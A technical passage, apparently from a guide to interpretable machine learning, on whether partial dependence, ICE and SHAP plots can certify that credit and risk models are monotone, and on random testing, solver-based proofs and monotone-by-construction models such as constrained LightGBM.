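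When the remaining sum is R, no row's change between two grid values can differ from the group's change by more than √(2R). This guarantee holds for every row in the sample, but it is weak. With 200 rows, 20 grid values and a typical distance of 0.1, R is 200 × 20 × 0.01 = 40, so the group's curve would have to rise by about 9 at every step to rule out a fall in any row. An analyst who has calculated R already has the ICE curves and can get a better answer by checking each one for falls.

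Herbinger and colleagues' GADGET method extends REPID to several features at once and to other plots. The ALE version looks for groups in which people near the same feature value have similar slopes, which is closest to what a monotonicity check needs. It also handled dependent features best. The researchers trained neural networks on 1,000 rows in which the feature of interest had a correlation of 0.9 with the feature it interacted with. The ALE version chose the right feature for its first split in all 30 runs, compared with 97% of runs for the SHAP version and 70% for the PD version. At correlations up to 0.7, all three versions always chose correctly.

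SHAP makes groups defined by several characteristics harder to find because it divides each interaction among all the features involved. In a simulation with five true groups, the SHAP version usually stopped after finding two. It did about as well as the other versions only when the software recalculated all the SHAP values after every split.

In theory, GADGET can remove all the remaining interaction if it is allowed to split on every feature involved and continues long enough. At the extreme, each group would contain a single row, and its curve would be that row's ICE curve. That curve would be exact for the row but wouldn't cover new applicants.

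Laberge and colleagues grow one tree of splits for all features and measure interaction by how much different explanations disagree. If a PD curve and the SHAP values differ by more than a constant, the model must contain interactions, so such a difference can be a useful warning. In the earlier lender example, the SHAP value of age was zero for all four applicants, which wrongly suggested that the model ignored age. But the PD curve for age took the values −1, 1 and 0, so comparing the two plots would have revealed the problem.

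Agreement at the real rows doesn't prove that the model has no interactions. Consider the model x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ with data in which x₂ and x₃ are always equal. The PD curve for x₁ is flat and its SHAP values are zero in every row, so the plots agree exactly. But when x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the prediction falls by 1 for each unit increase in x₁.

Laberge and colleagues fitted 540 trees of splits to 60 forests and boosted models on six datasets. The splits reduced disagreement more than random splits did, and more than an ordinary decision tree fitted to the models' predictions. On US census data used to predict high incomes, every tree of splits fitted to a random forest first separated married from unmarried people. Older age then counted against a high income for married people but in favour of one for unmarried people. Because of memory limits, they grew each tree from a sample of 600 rows, and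 such a sample has a 55% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) combine the two lines of work by choosing groups based on both feature dependence and interaction. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad group interacting features into sets and explain each set as a unit. They prove that once no interactions remain between the sets, there is a single best explanation. A monotonicity check must still separate the effects of features within a set, because a combined value for income and debt doesn't show what happens when income alone changes.

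### What a single attribution can establish

Regional methods are meant to simplify a model until its summaries become reliable. Two theoretical papers examine how much we can learn from explanations when there is no limit on the model's complexity.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study someone who knows a feature's attribution for one input and wants to know how the model behaves when that feature changes slightly. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

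- Completeness means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline data.
- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Both SHAP and integrated gradients have these properties.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline data include values of the feature outside the small interval of interest, and that the model could combine any behaviour inside the interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks are flexible enough for this. Under these assumptions, no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than a coin toss at telling whether a model increases or decreases in the interval. The share of increasing models that any such rule is guaranteed to identify and the corresponding share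 for decreasing models add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

Suppose a model has a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we know its SHAP value at x = 0. One possible model outputs x between −0.2 and 0.2, and another outputs −x in that range. Both output 0 at x = 0, so each model's SHAP value there is 0 minus its average output. If we lower their outputs outside that range until both averages are −1, both models have a SHAP value of 1 at x = 0, even though they slope in opposite directions there.

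This theorem is about one attribution at one input, so it doesn't directly apply to a dependence plot. The full SHAP dependence plot of a one-feature model is the model minus a constant, and it would distinguish the two models. The theorem doesn't cover PD or ALE curves either.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used a feature's attribution to predict whether the output would increase as the feature increased, then checked by querying the network. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the gradient, did much better on some of the tabular datasets.

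The prediction rule in these experiments compared each attribution with a threshold, so a high value counted as evidence that the output would rise. This is a poor way to use SHAP even with a simple model. If the model is f(x) = x₁, the SHAP value is x₁ minus its average. That value is negative whenever x₁ is below average, yet raising x₁ always raises the prediction. The trend of the points in a dependence plot is better evidence of direction than the sign of one point, but the experiments didn't test it.

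Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. In their example, with ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 queries would give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Their theorem still applies to SHAP under the same limit on the model's steepness.

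### What many explanations can establish

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) considers more types of explanation and allows more than one at a time. It starts with a class of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. The user learns the model's prediction for one input and then receives an explanation of that prediction. The explanation is *informative* if it narrows down how the model treats a random sample of other inputs, meaning that it rules out at least one pattern of predictions that the first prediction alone left possible.

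They assume continuous features whose data cover the whole space, and SHAP values calculated without error. Their results for interventional SHAP are as follows.

| Class of possible models | Is SHAP informative? |
|---|---|
| Decision trees of any depth | No |
| GAMs built from trees of any depth | No |
| Decision trees up to a fixed depth | Yes |

The proof for deep trees uses the fact that a row's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with the row. When features are continuous, randomly drawn people almost never share an exact value with the row. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore isolate each of these people in a tiny leaf and give them any prediction without changing the row's SHAP values. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so it can make only a few such adjustments.

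Gradients are also uninformative for differentiable models in general, even those that stay very close to a straight line, because small wiggles can give any slope at a single point. They become informative if the model's slope is limited and can't change too quickly.

Günther and colleagues prove that these negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. Their theorem therefore covers a SHAP dependence plot with 1,000 points, which the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not. Günther and colleagues' theorem isn't stated for PD curves, but the same reasoning applies to a curve on a finite grid. The curve depends only on inputs in which the feature equals one of the grid values, and a randomly drawn continuous value almost never equals one of them.

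The result for GAMs is consistent with their plots showing the model exactly, because a SHAP value shows the height of one component at one value, and a deep tree can jump anywhere between plotted values. A plot of 1,000 points is correct at those 1,000 values but doesn't show what the model does between them. To certify monotonicity from the plot, an analyst needs additivity to know that the curve applies to everyone, and also needs the tree's thresholds, or some other limit on sudden jumps, to rule out unseen changes between the points.

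This is also consistent with the proof that a falling PD curve refutes monotonicity. A fall proves that a counterexample exists somewhere, but in a deep tree it may lie in a region so small that we can infer nothing from it about a random sample of people.

"Informative" is a much weaker property than it may sound. An explanation qualifies if it rules out a single pattern of predictions, and Günther and colleagues stress that this is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful. A limit on tree depth can also be nearly useless. A sum of 300 trees of depth 3 equals one tree of depth at most 900, so SHAP is formally informative for such models, but noticing any restriction might take an astronomically large sample.

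A SHAP dependence plot can mislead even for a tree of depth 2. A tree that splits on a feature and on group membership can reproduce the earlier example in which the feature's SHAP values rise for everybody while predictions fall for 10% of people. SHAP is still informative for trees of this depth.

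## Which methods can certify monotonicity?

There are two main ways to certify that a model is monotone. A solver can prove that a stated range of inputs contains no counterexample, or a developer can use a training method that only produces monotone models. Plots and random tests require only the ability to run the model and read its predictions, but both of these methods require more.

| Method | Access needed | Domain covered | What a pass means | Main cost |
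|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Predictions | The population that the rows come from | Violations are probably rare | One prediction per row and grid value |
| Testing guided by an imitation of the model | Predictions | Only the inputs tested | The search found no violation | Training the imitation and running the tests |
| Proof by a solver | All the trees or weights | Every input in a stated range | The model is monotone | Seconds to hours, and the solver may not finish |
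| Monotone by construction | Control over training | Every numerical input | The model is monotone, if the software works as intended | Sometimes accuracy |

### Random testing

The simplest test draws rows at random and checks their ICE curves for falls. If a share p of the population has a fall somewhere on the grid, the chance that n random rows all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

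p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 rows show no violation, we can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of rows have one.

For a lender that scores a million applicants a year, 0.1% is still 1,000 people. With a grid of 50 values, the test takes 150,000 predictions. To lower the limit to one person in a million, the lender would need 3 million rows and 150 million predictions, and the model could still have a violation that the test missed.

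The limit applies only to the population that the rows come from, so a lender that moves into a new region needs new rows. The rows should also be ones the model wasn't trained on, because it may behave better on its training rows than on new applicants. Testing several features at once weakens the result. To keep the overall risk of a mistake at 5% across the 16 fully constrained features in the FICO data, each test can have a risk of only 0.05/16, which raises the limit for each feature to about 5.8/n, or 0.19% for 3,000 rows.

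### How many tests are enough in theory

Theoretical computer scientists study how few queries it takes to tell whether an unknown function has a property. In the standard problem for monotonicity, the function has n yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and it counts as monotone only if it is monotone in every input. A function is ε-far from monotone if making it monotone requires changing at least a fraction ε of its 2ⁿ outputs. A tester must accept any monotone function with probability at least two thirds, and reject any ε-far function with probability at least two thirds. It may give either answer for functions in between.

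An algorithm from 2018 can test monotonicity with about √n queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* that no algorithm can do much better, even if it chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. For any c > 0, there is a distance ε at which every tester needs on the order of n^(0.5 − c) queries. The best earlier lower bound was about n^(1/3).

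Chen and colleagues' proof builds on an older construction that divides the inputs into many small regions. Within each region, the output depends on one hidden feature. Raising that feature raises the output in one collection of functions and lowers it in another. To tell the two collections apart, a tester must find two inputs in the same region that differ in the hidden feature. Changing many features at once is more likely to change the hidden one, but it usually moves the input out of the region. Chen and colleagues nest the regions in several levels, which blocks the shortcuts that algorithms could use against earlier versions of the construction.

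Later work has extended the problem to quantum computers. To find a violation, the search in *Quantum Copy Complexity of Testing Monotonicity and Other Properties* (2026) picks a random input and then raises or lowers a random set of its features together. An ordinary tester can use the same kind of search.

A function with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, while the square root of 100 is 10. A small number of queries can be enough because an ε-far function violates monotonicity in many places. A tester may accept a model that violates monotonicity for one input in a billion, but a certificate must not.

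Certifying an arbitrary function from its outputs alone takes far more queries. Suppose a function of n yes-or-no features returns 0 for every input, and we want to prove that it is monotone in its first feature. If we skip an input where the first feature is "no", that input might return 1, and changing the feature to "yes" would then lower the output to 0, violating monotonicity. We therefore have to try all 2ⁿ⁻¹ such inputs, which is about 537 million for 30 features. Exhaustive testing can certify a model with few possible inputs, but otherwise a certificate needs some knowledge of how the model works.

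### Testing guided by an imitation of the model

Random tests can miss rare violations, so Sharma and Wehrheim developed a way to choose better test inputs without looking inside the model. Sharma and Wehrheim train a decision tree to imitate it and then search the tree for violations:

1. They run the model on a set of inputs, about 90% random and 10% from the training data, and train the tree on its answers.
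2. They translate the tree into logical formulas and ask a solver for two inputs that violate monotonicity in the tree. For the toy loan tree, the solver found the counterexample given earlier, with contracts of 9 and 10.
3. They ask the solver for more pairs, either by forbidding values that it has already used or by forcing it onto other branches of the tree.
4. They run the real model on these pairs. If its predictions for a pair are in the wrong order, they have found a genuine counterexample and stop.
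5. If not, they add the model's answers to the tree's training data wherever the tree was wrong, retrain it and search again.

If the solver proves that the tree is monotone, the search also stops, but this doesn't prove that the model is monotone, because the model may differ from the tree. In the experiments, 7 of the 90 searches ended this way at the first tree.

Sharma and Wehrheim produced the 90 models by training nine algorithms on ten public datasets. Eight of the algorithms were ordinary ones, such as random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The ninth was LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, with constraints that should have made its models monotone. For each dataset, they chose a group of features and expected the output to rise with each one. Their tests could raise several of these features at once. If raising several together lowers the prediction, raising them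 one at a time must also lower it at some step, so every violation they found implies a counterexample for a single feature.

They compared their method with two others. Adaptive random testing repeatedly generates random pairs and keeps the one furthest from those already chosen, so that the tests spread out. Property-based testing generates inputs with a general software-testing tool. Each method could try about 1,000 pairs per model, and the results are averages over ten runs.

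| Models | Violations found with an imitation tree | With adaptive random testing | With property-based testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 without constraints | 66 | 58 | 42 |
| 10 constrained LightGBM models | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All 90 | 68 | 58 | 42 |

The imitation tree missed nine models in which at least one other method found a violation. All nine were trained on two datasets that the algorithms had trouble learning, and Sharma and Wehrheim suspect that the tree imitated these models poorly. With these nine, the methods found violations in 77 models, including 75 of the 80 without constraints. A model without constraints is therefore very unlikely to be monotone by chance, at least in a whole group of features. Nobody knows how many of the other 13 models are monotone, because the study had no independent way to find out.

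The violations in the two LightGBM models were hard to find. The search had to retrain the tree 35 times on average for one and 18 times for the other, but ten times or fewer for most of the remaining models. A thousand random tests would have found no violations in either LightGBM model.

### Proving that trees are monotone

An analyst who can read the model can check it directly instead of using an imitation. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes, one for each leaf. The tree violates monotonicity exactly when two leaves share some values of every other feature and the leaf with the higher values of the feature of interest has the lower output. A program can check every pair of leaves for such a violation. In the toy loan tree, one leaf gives a high loan for short contracts and incomes of at least 30, and another gives a medium loan for long contracts and incomes below 50. Both allow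 incomes between 30 and 50, so the tree is not monotone in contract length.

This check is exact and takes almost no time, but people don't always use it. *Talking Trees* (2025) prompted the language model GPT-5 to build monotonic decision trees, then scored them with ICE curves. The top score means "perfect monotonicity", but only across the rows examined. Comparing the leaves would have shown whether each tree was monotonic for every input.

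Sums of trees are harder to check because each tree divides the inputs differently. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, although most are impossible. A solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) used a solver to check whether stronger shaking ever lowers a model's predicted risk that the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. For a monotone model, comparing two inputs that differ only in the strength of shaking took 480 seconds. Checking its 100 trees separately took less than a second each, and because every tree was monotone, so was their sum.

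The faster check works well for models trained under monotonicity constraints, which make every tree monotone. In an ordinary boosted model, some trees will probably fail, and the analyst then has to use the slower check.

Unlike PD plots, solvers also let an analyst define the domain precisely. The earthquake study limited its features to physically possible ranges. Similarly, a lender could add the rule that FICO's second inquiry count never exceeds the first, which would exclude impossible applicants from the solver's search.

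### Proving that a neural network is monotone

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, developed a similar proof for neural networks. They use networks with ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, passes on the total if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. A small network of this kind has the form

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙ ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ).

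Each neuron is either on or off at a given input. The slope of the prediction with respect to a feature is therefore the sum of aᵢ × (neuron i's weight on that feature) over the neurons that are on. The network is monotone if this sum is never negative, and the proof takes four steps:

1. Give each neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off.
2. Work out the highest and lowest total that each neuron can receive when every feature stays within its range. Use these limits to write linear inequalities that link the on-off variables to the input.
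3. Ask a solver for the lowest slope that satisfies all the inequalities.
4. If the lowest slope is zero or more, the network is monotone. If it is negative, the solver also returns an input where the prediction falls.

For example, take the network

f = 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

with both features between 0 and 1.

| x₁ + x₂ | First neuron | Second neuron | Slope for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
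| Below 0.5 | Off | Off | 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | On | Off | 2 |
| Above 1 | On | On | 1 |
| Impossible | Off | On | −1 |

The second neuron can't be on while the first is off. The inequalities exclude that case, so the solver finds a lowest slope of 0 and certifies the network. If the second neuron had a weight of −3 instead of −1, the slope above 1 would be −1. Raising x₁ from 0.5 to 1 with x₂ at 0.5 would then lower the output from 1 to 0.5.

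The solver can sometimes certify a network before it finds the exact minimum slope. It keeps a lower bound on the slope as it runs, and the network is certified as soon as this bound reaches zero. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the proof took less than four seconds for networks with 100 neurons in the first layer, on a computer with 48 processor cores.

Deeper networks are much harder to check because the slope depends on every path from the feature to the output, and a path counts only if all its neurons are on. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons each have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths. Liu and colleagues report that solvers cannot finish checking a network of this size within a time limit such as an hour. They therefore split deep networks into blocks of two layers and prove that each block is monotone. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network. But a monotone network can contain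 blocks that aren't monotone, so failing this check doesn't prove that the network isn't monotone.

To get networks that pass, they add a penalty during training for negative slopes at 1,024 randomly chosen inputs. If the solver rejects the trained network, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. The penalty alone doesn't guarantee monotonicity, as they show with a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about whether people arrested in Florida go on to commit another crime. The network's predicted risk should rise with four features that count earlier offences. For one person in the data, the plots for all four features rose. Yet lowering several of the counts together also raised the predicted risk. Lowering at least one count on its own must therefore raise the risk at some input that none of the person's four plots includes.

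### How far solvers can go

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that checking monotonicity in neural networks is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, which means proving that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer. The problem is even harder for networks with smooth, S-shaped activation functions.

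The link with robustness also helps, because many researchers work on robustness and the same solvers apply to monotonicity. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes rapid recent progress in the size of the networks these solvers can handle.

Even so, exact proofs over the full range of inputs remain difficult for networks of modest size. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) offers two ways to check networks of any depth. One extends the method of Liu and colleagues, and the other divides the inputs into smaller and smaller boxes and calculates limits on the slope in each. If the second method runs out of time, it can still report what share of the input space it has proved monotone and what share violates the rule. In unconstrained networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons, almost every neuron could be either on or off somewhere in the full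 range of inputs, so the solver could fix the state of very few in advance. The FICO network discussed earlier had two layers of 512 neurons, so proving that it is monotone in the 15 features that passed the plots would be a much larger task.

Proving monotonicity is much easier for one row at a time. *veriFIRE* (2026) did this for an industrial system that detects wildfires in images. Each check took one background and one target and varied the target's intensity over a continuous range. Such a proof works like an ICE curve with no gaps between grid points, but it doesn't cover any other row.

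### Models that are monotone by construction

Developers who control the training can build a model that is monotonic by construction, so they don't need to search for counterexamples. The simplest such model adds a rising function of the feature to a function of the other features. Boosted trees with monotonicity constraints also allow the feature to interact with the others.

When a constrained tree splits on income, the side with higher incomes must get the higher output. Later splits could still push some outputs on the low side above some on the high side. LightGBM's basic method prevents this with a fixed boundary. *Monotonic Constraints in LightGBM* gives an example where the two sides start at 0.3 and 0.6. The boundary is halfway between them, at 0.45, so later leaves must stay at or below 0.45 on the low side and at or above it on the high side.

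This rule is stricter than monotonicity requires. If the lowest output on the high side ends up at 0.6, the low side could safely go up to 0.6. *Less restrictive monotone constraints* (CharlesAuguste, 2019), a proposal to LightGBM's developers, offered two looser methods, and *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Malory and Smirnov, 2020) describes them in more detail. The intermediate method uses the actual outputs on the other side as limits instead of the midpoint. The advanced method also lets the limits vary with the other features. According to LightGBM's documentation, the basic method is still the default, although it "over-constrains the predictions". The intermediate method slows training only very slightly and should give significantly better results.

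*DISSOLVR* (2026), a study of how well chemicals dissolve, proves that adding up boosted trees with nonnegative learning rates preserves monotonicity. The guarantee covers every number the software accepts, including special codes. FICO's negative codes would count as very low values, so a developer has to mark them as missing before training.

Other models build the rule into their structure:

- A lattice stores an output for each corner of a grid and interpolates between them. It is monotone in a feature if the output never falls from one corner to the next in that direction, which is a simple condition to enforce. But a lattice for 20 features has at least 2²⁰ corners, or about a million, so developers usually combine many small lattices.
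- A ReLU network whose weights are all zero or more is monotone in every feature. It is also convex, so its slope can only grow as a feature increases. It can't represent a risk that rises and then levels off.
- A min-max network combines rising straight-line functions by taking minimums and maximums. In theory it can approximate any monotone function, but Liu and colleagues report that it doesn't work well in practice.

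### When constraints fail

The two faulty LightGBM models show that this kind of guarantee depends on the software. Sharma and Wehrheim don't identify the cause, so it is unclear whether a later version fixed it. LightGBM's developers reorganized the constraint code and extended its tests in February and March 2020, shortly after the study.

The LightGBM developers did not fix every known problem. The GitHub post *Monotone constraint with Quantile distribution does not work correctly* (maurever, September 2020) includes a short program in which version 2.3.1 ignored a constraint when predicting a quantile, such as the value that 40% of outcomes fall below. A LightGBM developer explained that for quantiles and mean absolute error, the software recalculates each leaf's output separately after building the tree, which breaks the constraint. The developers later listed support for monotone constraints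 with quantile prediction as a feature request. A user in the forum thread *Quantile loss function in lightGBM* tried the combination with another version and got an error message instead of a model, which is safer than a model that silently breaks the constraint.

That bug probably doesn't explain the two violations, because the study predicted categories. Another possible cause is how boosted trees handle more than two categories. They usually calculate a separate score for each category and choose the highest. Even if every score rises with income, the chosen category can get worse. For example, the score for a medium loan might rise from 1 to 3 while the score for a high loan rises from 2 to 2.5. The applicant would drop from a high loan to a medium one although every score obeys the constraint. A newer version of the software would not necessarily prevent this.

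LightGBM's current documentation lists two more exceptions. The library can't constrain categorical features, and it doesn't enforce constraints when fitting linear models in the leaves, an alternative to fixed leaf values. Developers who rely on constraints should therefore check the finished model, and the tree-by-tree proof is quick for boosted trees.

### What monotonicity costs in accuracy

A constrained model can't fit its training data better than the best unconstrained model of the same type, because unconstrained training could also have produced the constrained model. The constrained model can still predict new cases better if the constraint is true of the world and stops the model from learning noise.

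Liu and colleagues compared several monotone methods on COMPAS and on about half a million loans from the lender LendingClub. The table shows the share of test cases each method predicted correctly.

| Method | COMPAS | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained boosted trees (XGBoost) | 68.5% | 63.7% |
| Network with non-negative weights | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% |
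| Network certified by a solver | 68.8% | 65.2% |

The certified networks did best, but only by small margins. On the loan data, all the neural networks were within 0.3 percentage points of each other. The certified networks also had fewer parameters than the lattices (8,502 against 29,949 on the loan data). Liu and colleagues did not include an unconstrained model in the comparison, so the table doesn't show how the monotonicity requirement itself affects performance.

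*Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* made that comparison for boosted trees and found that the constrained model did somewhat worse. The constraints pulled everyone's predicted risk towards the average. Predicted risk fell more for borrowers who later defaulted than for those who repaid, so the constrained model separated the two groups less well, and some risky borrowers looked safer to the lender than they did without the constraints.

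### Using plots to guide the search

Plots are still useful for deciding where to look for violations. A dip in a PD or ALE curve implies a counterexample, so an analyst can inspect the rows that produced it. If there is no dip, the best places to search are features whose ICE curves spread apart or whose SHAP values scatter widely, especially in ranges where the average curve is nearly flat.

An analyst can add the most suspicious rows to the inputs for Sharma and Wehrheim's imitation tree, or have a solver check a small range around them before checking the whole domain. If the solver finds a counterexample, an ICE plot of that input and similar real rows can show how far the prediction falls and whether the fall affects anyone who might apply. Starting from the plots can save much computing time if the model turns out to be faulty.

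### Cheaper explanations for monotone models

Once a developer knows that a classifier is monotone in all its features, some exact explanations take little computation. In *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021) look for a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing this guarantee.

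The method keeps a low copy and a high copy of the input. For each feature in turn, it sets the feature to its minimum in the low copy and its maximum in the high copy, then runs the classifier on both. If the two predictions match, every input in between must get the same prediction, because the classifier is monotone. The feature is then free to vary. If the predictions differ, the method restores the feature's original value and adds the feature to the explanation.

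Their example is a grading rule that weights the quiz at 30%, the exam at 60% and homework at 10%, or uses the mark for an optional project if that is higher. A student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project gets 9.5, which is an A because it is at least 9. With a quiz mark of 0, the total would be 6.5, a C. With an exam mark of 0, it would be 3.5, an E. With a homework mark of 0, it would be 9, still an A, and a project could only raise the total. The quiz and exam marks are therefore enough to explain the grade.

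The method from Marques-Silva and colleagues runs the classifier twice per feature, so a model with 23 features needs only 46 predictions. It assumes that the classifier is monotone. Without monotonicity, matching predictions at the two extremes would prove nothing about the inputs in between. Meeting the FICO requirements would not be enough, because they don't fully constrain every feature. If a developer has inferred monotonicity from a rising plot, an explanation that looks exact could be wrong.
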